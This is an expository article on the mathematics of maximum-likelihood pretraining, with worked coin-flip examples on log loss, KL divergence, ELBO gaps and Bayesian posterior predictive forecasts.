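# What maximum-likelihood pretraining optimises in a generative model

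## Likelihood, entropy and Bayesian prediction

A generative model is a probability distribution over data, such as text or images, from which a computer can draw new examples. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are the best-known kind. Developers build them in several stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, they adjust a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make a very large body of text as probable as possible under the model. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood. Machine learning researchers usually call it minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the same goal after taking a logarithm and changing the sign.

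Maximum-likelihood pretraining trains a model to predict the next piece of text. A model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the probabilities of the process that produced its training text. If that process has a hidden part, such as the author's identity, the ideal model would weigh the possibilities by Bayes' rule as the text goes on. Stating this exactly requires a few definitions from information theory and Bayesian statistics.

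### Tokens and the probability of a text

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. English tokens follow word boundaries more closely than German ones. The lecture *Tokenization* describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose the vocabulary. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of documents, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary has the desired size.

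An autoregressive model, the usual type, takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

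The same numbers give a probability for a whole text. Write q for the model and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the tokens, and read the upright bar as "given":

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences, so predicting one token at a time involves no assumption about language. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of the same textbook, gives an example from a small bigram model of questions people asked a restaurant guide in Berkeley. A bigram model predicts each word from the preceding word alone. For "I want English food" the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and, for the end of the sentence, 0.68. Their product is 0.000031. A large language model multiplies its factors in the same way, but computes each one from thousands of earlier tokens.

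### Likelihood and log loss

The likelihood is the probability a model assigns to observed data, viewed as a function of the model's parameters. Grosse's *Probabilistic Models* uses the example of a coin that landed heads 55 times in 100 flips. If θ is the probability of heads, the likelihood of the exact sequence of flips is θ⁵⁵ × (1 − θ)⁴⁵. For a fair coin (θ = 0.5), this is about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.55, the share of heads in the data.

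Probabilities as small as 10⁻³¹ are awkward to work with, and those of long documents can be too small for a computer to store. Practitioners therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative log-likelihood, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what occurred. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it has base e; one nat is about 1.44 bits. For Grosse's flips, the log loss is 100 bits at θ = 0.5 and 99.3 bits at θ = 0.55. The restaurant question splits up as follows.

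| Next token | Probability | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| whole sentence | 0.000031 | 15.0 |

Almost two thirds of the loss comes from one word, because few of the people who used the guide wanted English food. The sequence-level loss is 15 bits, and the token-level loss is the average over the five predictions, 3 bits. Researchers mostly report the token-level loss, which is comparable between two models only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

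Pretraining minimises this average. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. At each position the network receives the true preceding tokens, whatever it would have predicted itself, and returns its distribution over the next one. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability on the token that really came next. An optimisation method, gradient descent, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average:

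loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and Σₜ is the sum over positions. The probabilities of the wrong tokens do not appear in the formula. They matter only because the distribution must add up to 1, so any probability on a wrong token reduces the probability left for the right one.

Log loss grows without limit as the probability a model assigns to the actual outcome approaches zero. If a coin lands heads twice in two flips, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the probability of heads, is 1, and the loss on the first tail afterwards is infinite. Grosse uses this example to show how maximum likelihood goes wrong when data are scarce. This problem is why researchers measure loss on text held out of training.

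### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

So far the loss belongs to one particular text. Averaging over all the texts that a process might produce gives the quantities of information theory. Let p be the true distribution of the data and q the model. Then

- entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)
- cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)
- KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

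with each sum running over all possible outcomes x. The entropy is the expected log loss of a predictor whose probabilities are the true ones, and no predictor can have a lower expected loss. The cross-entropy is the expected log loss of the model on data from p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between them: the extra loss from using q in place of p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

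These quantities are also message lengths. Jurafsky and Martin borrow an example from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory, in which a gambler sends a bookmaker the name of one of eight horses. Three binary digits are enough to identify any horse. If the gambler picks the horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the remaining four, 1/64 each, a better code uses 0 for the most likely horse, 10 for the next, then 110 and 1110, and six digits for each of the last four. The ideal length for an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a horse with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits and one with probability 1/64 gets 6. The average message is 2 bits long, which is the entropy of the choice.

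The three-digit code would be ideal if all eight horses had probability 1/8, so using it amounts to adopting a uniform model q. Its average length of 3 bits is the cross-entropy of that model on the gambler's real choices. The 1 bit per message that the gambler wastes is the KL divergence.

Most probabilities are not powers of one half, so most tokens would ideally take a fractional number of bits, which is impossible when each token is encoded separately. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the text as a whole. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that, with this method, any autoregressive model yields a code whose length for a complete text exceeds the model's log loss in bits by at most 2, however long the text is. This is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the size of the compressed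 data, with the model as the compressor.

We cannot compute these sums for natural text because nobody can write down p, but we can estimate the cross-entropy from a data set, which is a sample from p. *Pretraining* (Welleck, 2025) derives maximum likelihood by noting that the KL divergence between data and model differs from the cross-entropy by a constant that does not depend on the weights, then estimating the cross-entropy with the average log loss over the data set. A measured loss is thus an estimate of an upper bound on the entropy of text. This estimate also relies on a theorem that lets one long sample replace the average over all texts. The theorem requires a process whose statistics stay the same over time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that natural language does not meet this condition, so the replacement is only approximate.

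Papers on language models often report perplexity instead of cross-entropy. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the token-level cross-entropy in bits, so a loss of 3 bits per token corresponds to a perplexity of 8, the same loss as a uniform guess among eight tokens.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

The remaining definitions concern data from a process with a hidden part. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.8. Someone draws a coin without knowing its kind, flips it repeatedly and records the sequence of results. The coin is the source of the sequence. The prior is the distribution over sources before any data. Here it is one half for each kind, so the forecast probability of heads on the first flip is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

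Now the first flip lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each source by the probability that this source gave to the data, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the 0.8 coin the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for the 0.2 coin it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After division by their sum, 0.5, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. This is the posterior distribution. (That the posterior on the 0.8 coin is also 0.8 is an accident of the equal prior and the symmetrical biases.)

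The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast of the next observation, averaged over the sources with their posterior probabilities as weights. For another head it is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The figure of 0.68 is the expected frequency of a second head among sequences that begin with a head, although neither coin has that bias. Out of 1,000 sequences made this way, about 500 begin with a head, 400 from the 0.8 coin and 100 from the 0.2 coin. About 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100 continue with a second head, which makes 340 out of 500, or 68 per cent.

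Someone who settled on the more likely coin after the first head would forecast 0.8 for a second head. Their expected log loss on the second flip would be 0.96 bits, against 0.90 bits for the posterior predictive forecast of 0.68. A general proof shows that no forecast beats the posterior predictive on average when the prior is correct. The two forecasts converge as data accumulate. Grosse works through the case of a coin whose probability of heads has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The posterior predictive probability of heads is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After two heads in two flips, it is 0.75, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the values are 0.549 and 0.55.

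Maximum likelihood and Bayesian prediction are rival methods for a single coin, but in pretraining they operate at different levels. Developers use maximum likelihood to fit the network's weights, which gives them one set of weights and no probability distribution over alternatives. The Bayesian part, if there is one, lies in the forecasts that the fitted network makes within a sequence. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes this distinction explicitly, claiming a posterior predictive over the hidden source of the data but no posterior over weights. A network trained on many sequences from the box of coins would be Bayesian in this sense if its forecast of heads moved from 0.5 to 0.68 after a first head, with no change to its weights. Adapting to the text in the prompt in this way is called in-context learning.

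### Pretraining and later training

Few people use a language model that has only been pretrained. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages of training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses and train the model to produce the one that a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the successful attempts.

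Instruction tuning keeps the log loss but changes the data, so the definitions above still apply with a different p. Preference alignment and reinforcement learning replace the log loss with some form of reward, so the resulting model may no longer be trained to match the probabilities of any body of text. Statements about what maximum likelihood optimises therefore apply mainly to base models, which have only been pretrained.

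Even for a base model, p is the distribution of text in its training corpus, not of language in general. The training data for Meta's Llama 3 contained 15 trillion tokens, according to Welleck. Developers assemble such a corpus largely from web pages, strip out menus and duplicates, filter for quality and mix in books or code. These choices determine p, so a developer who doubles the share of code changes the distribution that the model fits.

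### Proofs, small experiments and large models

Claims about what pretraining optimises rest on very different kinds of evidence. One kind is mathematical proof, which can establish which function has the lowest expected loss for every data distribution that meets the proof's assumptions. Such proofs typically assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Agarwal and colleagues note that their version of the theorem holds for any architecture, so it does not show whether a particular network can represent the lowest-loss function or reach it through training.

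Experiments on small networks address that gap. Researchers design a process simple enough that they can calculate the correct posterior at every step, train a network on its output and compare the network's predictions with the Bayesian ones. Agarwal and colleagues call such set-ups "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, the network must predict a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings and the training set contains 100,000, so memorising earlier examples does not help with a new one. A close match is therefore strong evidence that training can find the Bayesian answer, at least for this kind of process and a network of about 2.7 million parameters.

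Large language models are the case of most interest and the hardest to check, because natural text comes with no correct posterior to compare against. Researchers can measure a model's loss on text, or put an artificial problem with a known answer into the prompt. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) encountered difficulties with the prompt method in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. Their network of 2.8 million parameters had to infer from examples which family of rules a mapping came from, and the entropy of its predictions matched the exact Bayesian value to within 0.01 bits. Leading commercial models had errors about 55 times as large on the same tasks. However, the researchers had the full output distribution only for their own network. For the commercial models they had either the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens or a small number of samples, so they treat the factor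 of 55 as showing the direction of the difference rather than its exact size. The commercial models had also never trained on sequences from the process that generated the tasks, so even an exact measurement would have compared them with a Bayesian predictor whose prior did not match their training data.

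## The loss splits into entropy and a divergence

A model's expected log loss has two parts: the entropy of the data, which no training can reduce, and the KL divergence between the data and the model. The split takes one line of algebra. Replace log q(x) in the cross-entropy with log p(x) − log [p(x) / q(x)]:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy does not depend on the weights, so minimising the expected loss also minimises the divergence. The entropy also cancels when researchers compare the losses of two models on the same data.

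### The minimum lies at the true distribution

Gibbs' inequality states that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The proof rests on one fact about natural logarithms: ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. (The line u − 1 touches the curve ln u at that point and lies above it everywhere else.) Set u = q(x) / p(x), and sum over the outcomes that can occur, those with p(x) > 0:

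−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for these outcomes add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) at every outcome that can occur, which leaves no probability for other outcomes. If the model gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur, the divergence is infinite.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 and a model assigns probability 1/2 to each side. The coin's entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. The model's loss is 1 bit on every flip, so the cross-entropy is 1 bit and the divergence is the remaining 0.189 bits.

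| Model's probability of heads | Cross-entropy in bits | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 0.70 | 0.820 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.944 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 1.672 | 0.861 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

Small errors in the model's probabilities add very little to the loss. Near the minimum, the divergence is about ½ Σ (q − p)² / p nats, which follows from an approximation that *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) uses for each term of the sum. Halving the errors therefore cuts the extra loss to about a quarter. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. For the fair model, KL(p‖q) is 0.189 bits and KL(q‖p) is 0.208 bits. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q), the forward KL.

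### Sequences

The same identity holds for whole texts. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (Kim, de Wynter and colleagues, 2026) proves it for sequences of a fixed length T. The next-token losses add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so the expected total is the cross-entropy between the data's and the model's distributions over sequences. This equals the entropy of the data distribution plus the forward KL divergence between the two distributions.

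The divergence also breaks up by position. The logarithm of p(x) / q(x) for a sequence is the sum of the logarithms of the next-token ratios, and averaging over the data gives

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ average over prefixes from p of KL(p(next | prefix)‖q(next | prefix))

Every term is at least zero, so the total is zero only if the model has the right next-token distribution after every prefix that can occur. The loss does not constrain the model after prefixes that never occur in the data.

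For the box of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, a model that always forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads is right about the first flip, which has an entropy of 1 bit. After a first head the correct forecast is 0.68, and after a first tail it is 0.32, so the second flip has an entropy of 0.904 bits given the first result. Over two flips, the model's loss is 2 bits and the entropy is 1.904 bits. The divergence is the remaining 0.096 bits, all of which comes from ignoring the first result when forecasting the second.

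### The gradient

A network does not return probabilities directly. It returns a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy becomes

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the left-hand sum with respect to zₖ is −pₖ, and the derivative of the logarithm is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qₖ. So the gradient is qₖ − pₖ, the model's probability minus the data's. As Amos points out, the forward KL has the same gradient, because the entropy of p does not depend on the logits.

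Each training example gives only the token that came next, so p is replaced by 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44. If "all" is the next word, the gradients for the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A step against the gradient raises the logit of "all" and lowers each of the others in proportion to its token's probability. Over many occurrences of the same context, the gradients cancel when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

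Real computers only approximate this balance. Amos shows that when q and p are nearly equal, rounding can erase the small difference between them or produce a nonzero gradient where the true gradient is zero, but does not measure the effect on training. Sharing the same weights across all contexts is a more important limit, because a change that improves the forecast in one context can worsen it in another.

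### The minimiser of the training loss

Developers have a sample from p, not p itself. Let p̂ be the empirical distribution, which gives each training document its share of the data set. The average loss per document is

−Σ p̂(x) log q(x) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖q)

This is the same identity with p̂ in place of p, so by Gibbs' inequality the loss is now lowest at q = p̂. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states this result with the condition that the model can represent p̂. A model with q = p̂ only repeats its training data. If it is trained on 1,000 different documents, it gives each a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss on a whole training document is about 10 bits, less than the small bigram model's loss on a five-token question. Its loss on any new document is infinite.

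The probability this model gives a next token is the fraction of training sequences beginning with the prefix that continue with that token. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that these fractions converge to the true probabilities as the number of sequences grows without limit. For long texts, no corpus comes close to that limit. Most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once, so the model gives probability 1 to the token that followed and 0 to every other token.

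Researchers have studied this problem most directly in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their training loss is a squared error in predicting the noise, but it has the same kind of minimiser. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact minimiser for a finite data set and shows that a model using it returns the training samples. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) concludes that diffusion models generalise because training does not fully minimise the loss. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the training and validation losses first fell together, then separated when the models began to copy training images.

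*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that, in experiments on photographs of faces, memorisation began later as the training set grew. With 32,768 images, the loss on held-out images was still close to the training loss after 11 million training steps. According to *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a compact network can represent the true solution, but a network needs to grow with the number of samples to represent the memorising one. These results are about images, but the algebra is the same for text. The training loss alone favours repeating the training data, so any generalisation must come from the limits of the network and the training procedure.

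### Four parts of the test loss

The loss on new data can therefore exceed the entropy for several reasons. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate the excess into approximation, statistical (or estimation) and optimisation error. For log loss, an exact version of the split is

test loss = entropy + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

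- Approximation error is the divergence KL(p‖q*), where q* is the best model that the network can represent.
- Estimation error is the extra expected loss of the model with the lowest training loss, compared with q*.
- Optimisation error is the extra expected loss of the model that training actually delivers, compared with the model with the lowest training loss.

The earlier coin, with heads probability 0.75, can illustrate the parts numerically. Suppose the model can only represent probabilities up to 0.7, and a sample of 20 flips contains 12 heads. The training loss is then lowest at 0.6, but training starts at 0.5 and stops early, at 0.55.

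| Model | Probability of heads | Expected loss in bits | Part added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.75 | 0.811 | entropy, 0.811 |
| Best the model can represent | 0.70 | 0.820 | approximation, 0.009 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.60 | 0.883 | estimation, 0.063 |
| Result of training | 0.55 | 0.935 | optimisation, 0.052 |

Optimisation error can be negative in this version. If training had started at 0.7 and stopped at 0.65 on the way down to 0.6, the expected loss would have been 0.845 bits, lower than at the minimum of the training loss. Stopping early helps a diffusion model in the same way when it prevents the model from copying its training data.

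Jiao and colleagues instead measure optimisation error on the training loss, where it cannot be negative, and derive an upper bound. Let s be the largest gap between training loss and expected loss for any model in the class. The trained model's expected loss is at most s above its training loss. That training loss exceeds the training loss of q* by no more than the optimisation error, and the training loss of q* is at most s above its expected loss. Together, these inequalities show that the trained model's expected loss exceeds the entropy by at most the approximation error plus the optimisation error plus 2s. For log loss, the bound needs some limit on the class, because s is infinite if the class includes a model that repeats the training data and gives zero probability to everything else.

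Large networks can make the approximation error small. Kim and colleagues study transformers (the architecture of most language models) that can approximate any continuous function of their input. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so they first mix each true next-token distribution with a small share α of the uniform distribution. If the network reproduces the logarithms of the mixed probabilities to within η, the divergence for a sequence of T tokens is at most T × (−log(1 − α) + 2η) nats. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.0005, that is about 0.002 nats per token. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a network of practical size is large enough.

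*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) combines approximation and estimation errors. Under its assumptions, the divergence shrinks as the sum of two power laws, one in the number of parameters and one in the amount of data, so the loss tends to the entropy as both grow. The divergence can be split in other ways without changing its total. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) compares the maximum-likelihood model with a Bayesian predictor and bounds the divergence using an approximation term, the Bayesian predictor's regret, a penalty for its prior, and the difference between the two predictors.

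### When the likelihood is only bounded

An autoregressive model returns the exact probability of any text. Many other generative models do not, because they build each example from a hidden variable z. To find the probability of an image x, one would have to add up q(x, z) over every possible z, which is usually infeasible. Developers instead introduce an auxiliary distribution r(z | x), a guess at the hidden variable behind a given x. For every z, log q(x) = log q(x, z) − log q(z | x). Averaging over r, and adding and subtracting log r(z | x), gives

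log q(x) = E_r[log q(x, z) − log r(z | x)] + KL(r(z | x)‖q(z | x))

where E_r is the average over r. By Gibbs' inequality the divergence on the right is at least zero, so the average on its own is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap is the divergence between the guess r and the model's own posterior over the hidden variable.

The box of coins shows the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. Let x be a first head and z the kind of coin. The model's probability of heads is 0.5, so its log loss is 1 bit. If r is the correct posterior, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 for the two kinds, the ELBO is −1 bit, which equals the log-likelihood. If r stays at 0.5 for each kind, the ELBO is −1.32 bits, and treating it as the log-likelihood overstates the loss by about a third.

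A developer who maximises the ELBO over the data therefore minimises

H(p) + KL(p‖q) + average over the data of KL(r(z | x)‖q(z | x))

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the two divergences the modelling error and the inference error. Training can lower the objective by reducing either one, so it may produce a model that fits the data slightly worse but has a posterior that r can match.

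In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network supplies r and a decoder network turns z into an image. The encoder usually outputs a Gaussian, which has a single peak. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that if the true posterior has several peaks, a deeper encoder does not close the gap, because its output is still a single Gaussian. If a very flexible decoder can model the data without z, the ELBO also has a maximum at which the encoder ignores x and z carries no information.

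Diffusion models fix r in advance as a process that adds noise in many small steps, and train a network to reverse it. The ELBO then includes a sum of divergences, one per denoising step, which reduce to weighted squared errors. Developers often drop the weights. The ideal prediction at each step is still the average noise given the noisy image, but the training loss no longer bounds the likelihood. A network that cannot fit every step perfectly may also balance its errors across steps differently.

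Diffusion models for text mask a random share of the tokens and train a network to restore them. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives their ELBO as the log-probability of the masked tokens, divided by the share masked and averaged over all shares. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood differs between models with different hidden variables, so comparing their ELBOs is unreliable.

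In *TUBE*, Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their model generated text in blocks of four tokens, in random order within each block. With only 24 possible orders per block, they could compute the exact perplexity, 18.46, by averaging over all of them. The ELBO gave an upper bound on perplexity of about 21.36. An ordinary autoregressive model had a perplexity of 17.54. In bits per token, their model's deficit was 0.28 by the ELBO but 0.07 by the exact perplexity, so inference error made up about three quarters of the apparent deficit.

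Exact calculation is infeasible for longer blocks, so Ivanov and colleagues bounded the likelihood from above using ln u ≤ u − 1, the inequality used to prove Gibbs' inequality. With blocks of 16 tokens, they placed the perplexity between 18.47 and 19.30. The autoregressive model had the better likelihood in every configuration they tested.

### The target is the corpus, whether or not it is true

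All these versions of the objective use the same p, the distribution of the corpus. Whether a claim is true affects the objective only by affecting what people write. If 30 per cent of the texts that open in a certain way continue with a false claim, the ideal model gives that claim a probability of 0.3. A model that moved this probability to the true claim would have a higher loss.

Some advocates of scaling nevertheless expected prediction alone to lead to superintelligence. A model must be able to add to continue "5 + 4 =" correctly, and similar reasoning seems to apply to every skill that leaves traces in text. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued that what a model can learn is limited by the structure of the world that all the texts together imply, rather than by the ability of the most capable author in the data.

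The counterargument is that a lower divergence only brings the model closer to the distribution of its corpus. Suppose a model contained a solution to the problem of alignment, which is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Given the prompt "The solution to alignment is", it should still continue as people on the internet do, with speculation or a remark that nobody has one. A prompt that claims to come from a textbook of 2050 does not help much, because the web pages that open this way today are not from 2050. Even a perfect Bayesian reader of the corpus would remain uncertain about some facts about the world, since many explanations fit the same text. The counterargument does not settle how much new knowledge a model could derive by combining what is already in the corpus, and it does not apply to a corpus that contains superintelligent work.

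Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply 83 by 97, but the predictor is given 8,051 and has to find 83. Once the product is known, the factors (smaller one first) have zero entropy, so any loss on them is divergence, which training pushes to remove. If the list gave the primes first, the entropy of a whole line would be the same, but the predictor would only have to multiply. Entropy measures what is unpredictable in principle, however much computation the prediction takes. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models will not factor large numbers in this way.

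Yudkowsky also uses human mistakes as an example. To predict which error a particular writer will make, a model needs to represent both the correct answer and the writer's habits, and it can be more capable than the writer. This is compatible with the counterargument to omniscience, because the corpus still determines what the model outputs, even though the computation behind those outputs may go beyond anything the corpus's authors did. The ideal model would factor 8,051 where the corpus lists products before factors, and would reproduce a common arithmetic error where the context suggests a writer who makes it.

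Yudkowsky also wrote that the task is harder than being a human, and readers on LessWrong objected. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the comparison a type error, because a task has a definite difficulty only relative to a required level of performance. Predicting the signals in a human retina is just as hard as predicting the internet if the standard is perfection. Yudkowsky replied that the post was meant to refute the narrower claim that a system trained to imitate human text has no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack. The decomposition supports this reply, since the divergence can still be positive when a model performs well beyond human level. Another commenter doubted that real architectures, with limited size and data, could ever predict that well. That doubt concerns approximation, estimation and optimisation error, which the location of the minimum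 does not determine.

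## Why the best predictor is a posterior predictive distribution

If every training sequence has a hidden source, the distribution that minimises the log loss is an average over sources, and its next-token probabilities are Bayesian forecasts. Ortega, Wang and colleagues derive this result in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) for networks trained on many related tasks. The derivation applies to any model that assigns probabilities to sequences.

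### The derivation

Each sequence x in the data comes from a source θ, which is drawn anew from a prior P(θ) for each sequence and generates x with probability P(x | θ). In the box of coins example, θ is the kind of coin and x is the record of flips.

The training data contain the sequences without their sources. The probability of a sequence x is therefore

P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

This average is the Bayes mixture. For two heads from the box it is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

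The log loss depends on the sequence and on the model's distribution q, but not on θ. Its expected value is an average over sources and then over the sequences from each source. Swapping the two sums gives

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log q(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log q(x)

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of the model on data from the mixture. By Gibbs' inequality, it is lowest when q equals the mixture.

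It remains to find the mixture's next-token probabilities. Each one is a ratio, the probability of the prefix with the next token added divided by the probability of the prefix. Writing the numerator as a sum over sources and applying Bayes' rule gives

P(next | prefix) = Σ_θ P(θ | prefix) P(next | θ, prefix)

This is the posterior predictive distribution. In the box of coins, the ratio gives the probability of a second head after a first as 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, which matches the earlier result from updating the probabilities of the two kinds of coin.

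The mixture's forecasts adapt because the weights on the sources change with the prefix, and they adapt quickly. The mixture gives any sequence at least P(θ) times the probability that source θ gives it, so its total regret against that source is at most −log P(θ). For the box of coins, this bound is 1 bit, however long the sequence. Ortega and colleagues also cite a theorem that the forecasts converge to those of the true source with probability one, even when the posterior does not converge. For example, if two sources give every sequence the same probability, no data can separate them, but they make the same forecasts.

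### The excess loss

The divergence between data and model splits by position, as the previous section showed. With the Bayes mixture as the data distribution, the expected loss on the next token is

loss = entropy of the next token given the prefix + average over prefixes of KL(posterior predictive‖model)

The excess training loss is thus the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the model. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the same identity for predicting a label from a set of labelled examples, the setting of the paper's prior-data fitted networks.

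Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, split the loss into three parts by measuring it against a predictor that knows the source. The table shows these parts for the second flip of a coin from the box, after the first flip came up heads.

| Forecast of a second head | Randomness of the coin | Not knowing the coin | Divergence from the posterior predictive | Total loss in bits |
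|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.722 | 0.182 | 0.096 | 1.000 |
| 0.68 | 0.722 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.904 |
| 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.962 |

Only the divergence depends on the model. Training cannot remove the 0.182 bits, because they reflect information missing from the prefix. More flips supply that information, and in this example the extra loss from not knowing the coin almost disappears within a few dozen flips.

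A similar identity holds for squared error, where the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive rather than the whole distribution. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the expected error into a "Bayes gap", which depends on the model, and a posterior variance, which does not. It also proves that if the training data mix several families of tasks, uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

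### A network need not compute a posterior

The formula for the ideal forecast contains the posterior, but a network can produce that forecast without computing the posterior. Ortega and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule is already built into how the training data are sampled. Sequences that share a prefix come disproportionately from the sources most likely to produce it, so their continuations follow the posterior predictive distribution. Among sequences from the box that begin with a head, 68 per cent have a head next. A network that matches this frequency makes the Bayesian forecast, whether or not anything inside it represents the two kinds of coin.

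As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the heavy computation happens once, during pretraining. Afterwards, a single pass through the network approximates the mapping from prompts to forecasts that Bayes' rule would define, without applying the rule to an explicit prior. Researchers call this amortised inference.

The network must retain whatever in the prefix matters for the forecast. For coin flips, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. Ten flips have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts of heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads one flip at a time and carries a memory state forward, on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a lattice very similar to the one formed by the counts of heads and tails. They made this comparison by eye. The training objective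 does not force a network to find the most compact summary, so another training run could produce a different internal arrangement with the same forecasts.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose now that each coin's probability of heads is uniform between 0 and 1. The sum over sources becomes an integral, and a particular sequence with k heads in n flips has probability

P(x) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

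One more head raises both k and n by 1. The forecast of another head is the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

[(k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This proves Laplace's rule of succession, the formula that the first section used for such a coin. It gives the share of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record.

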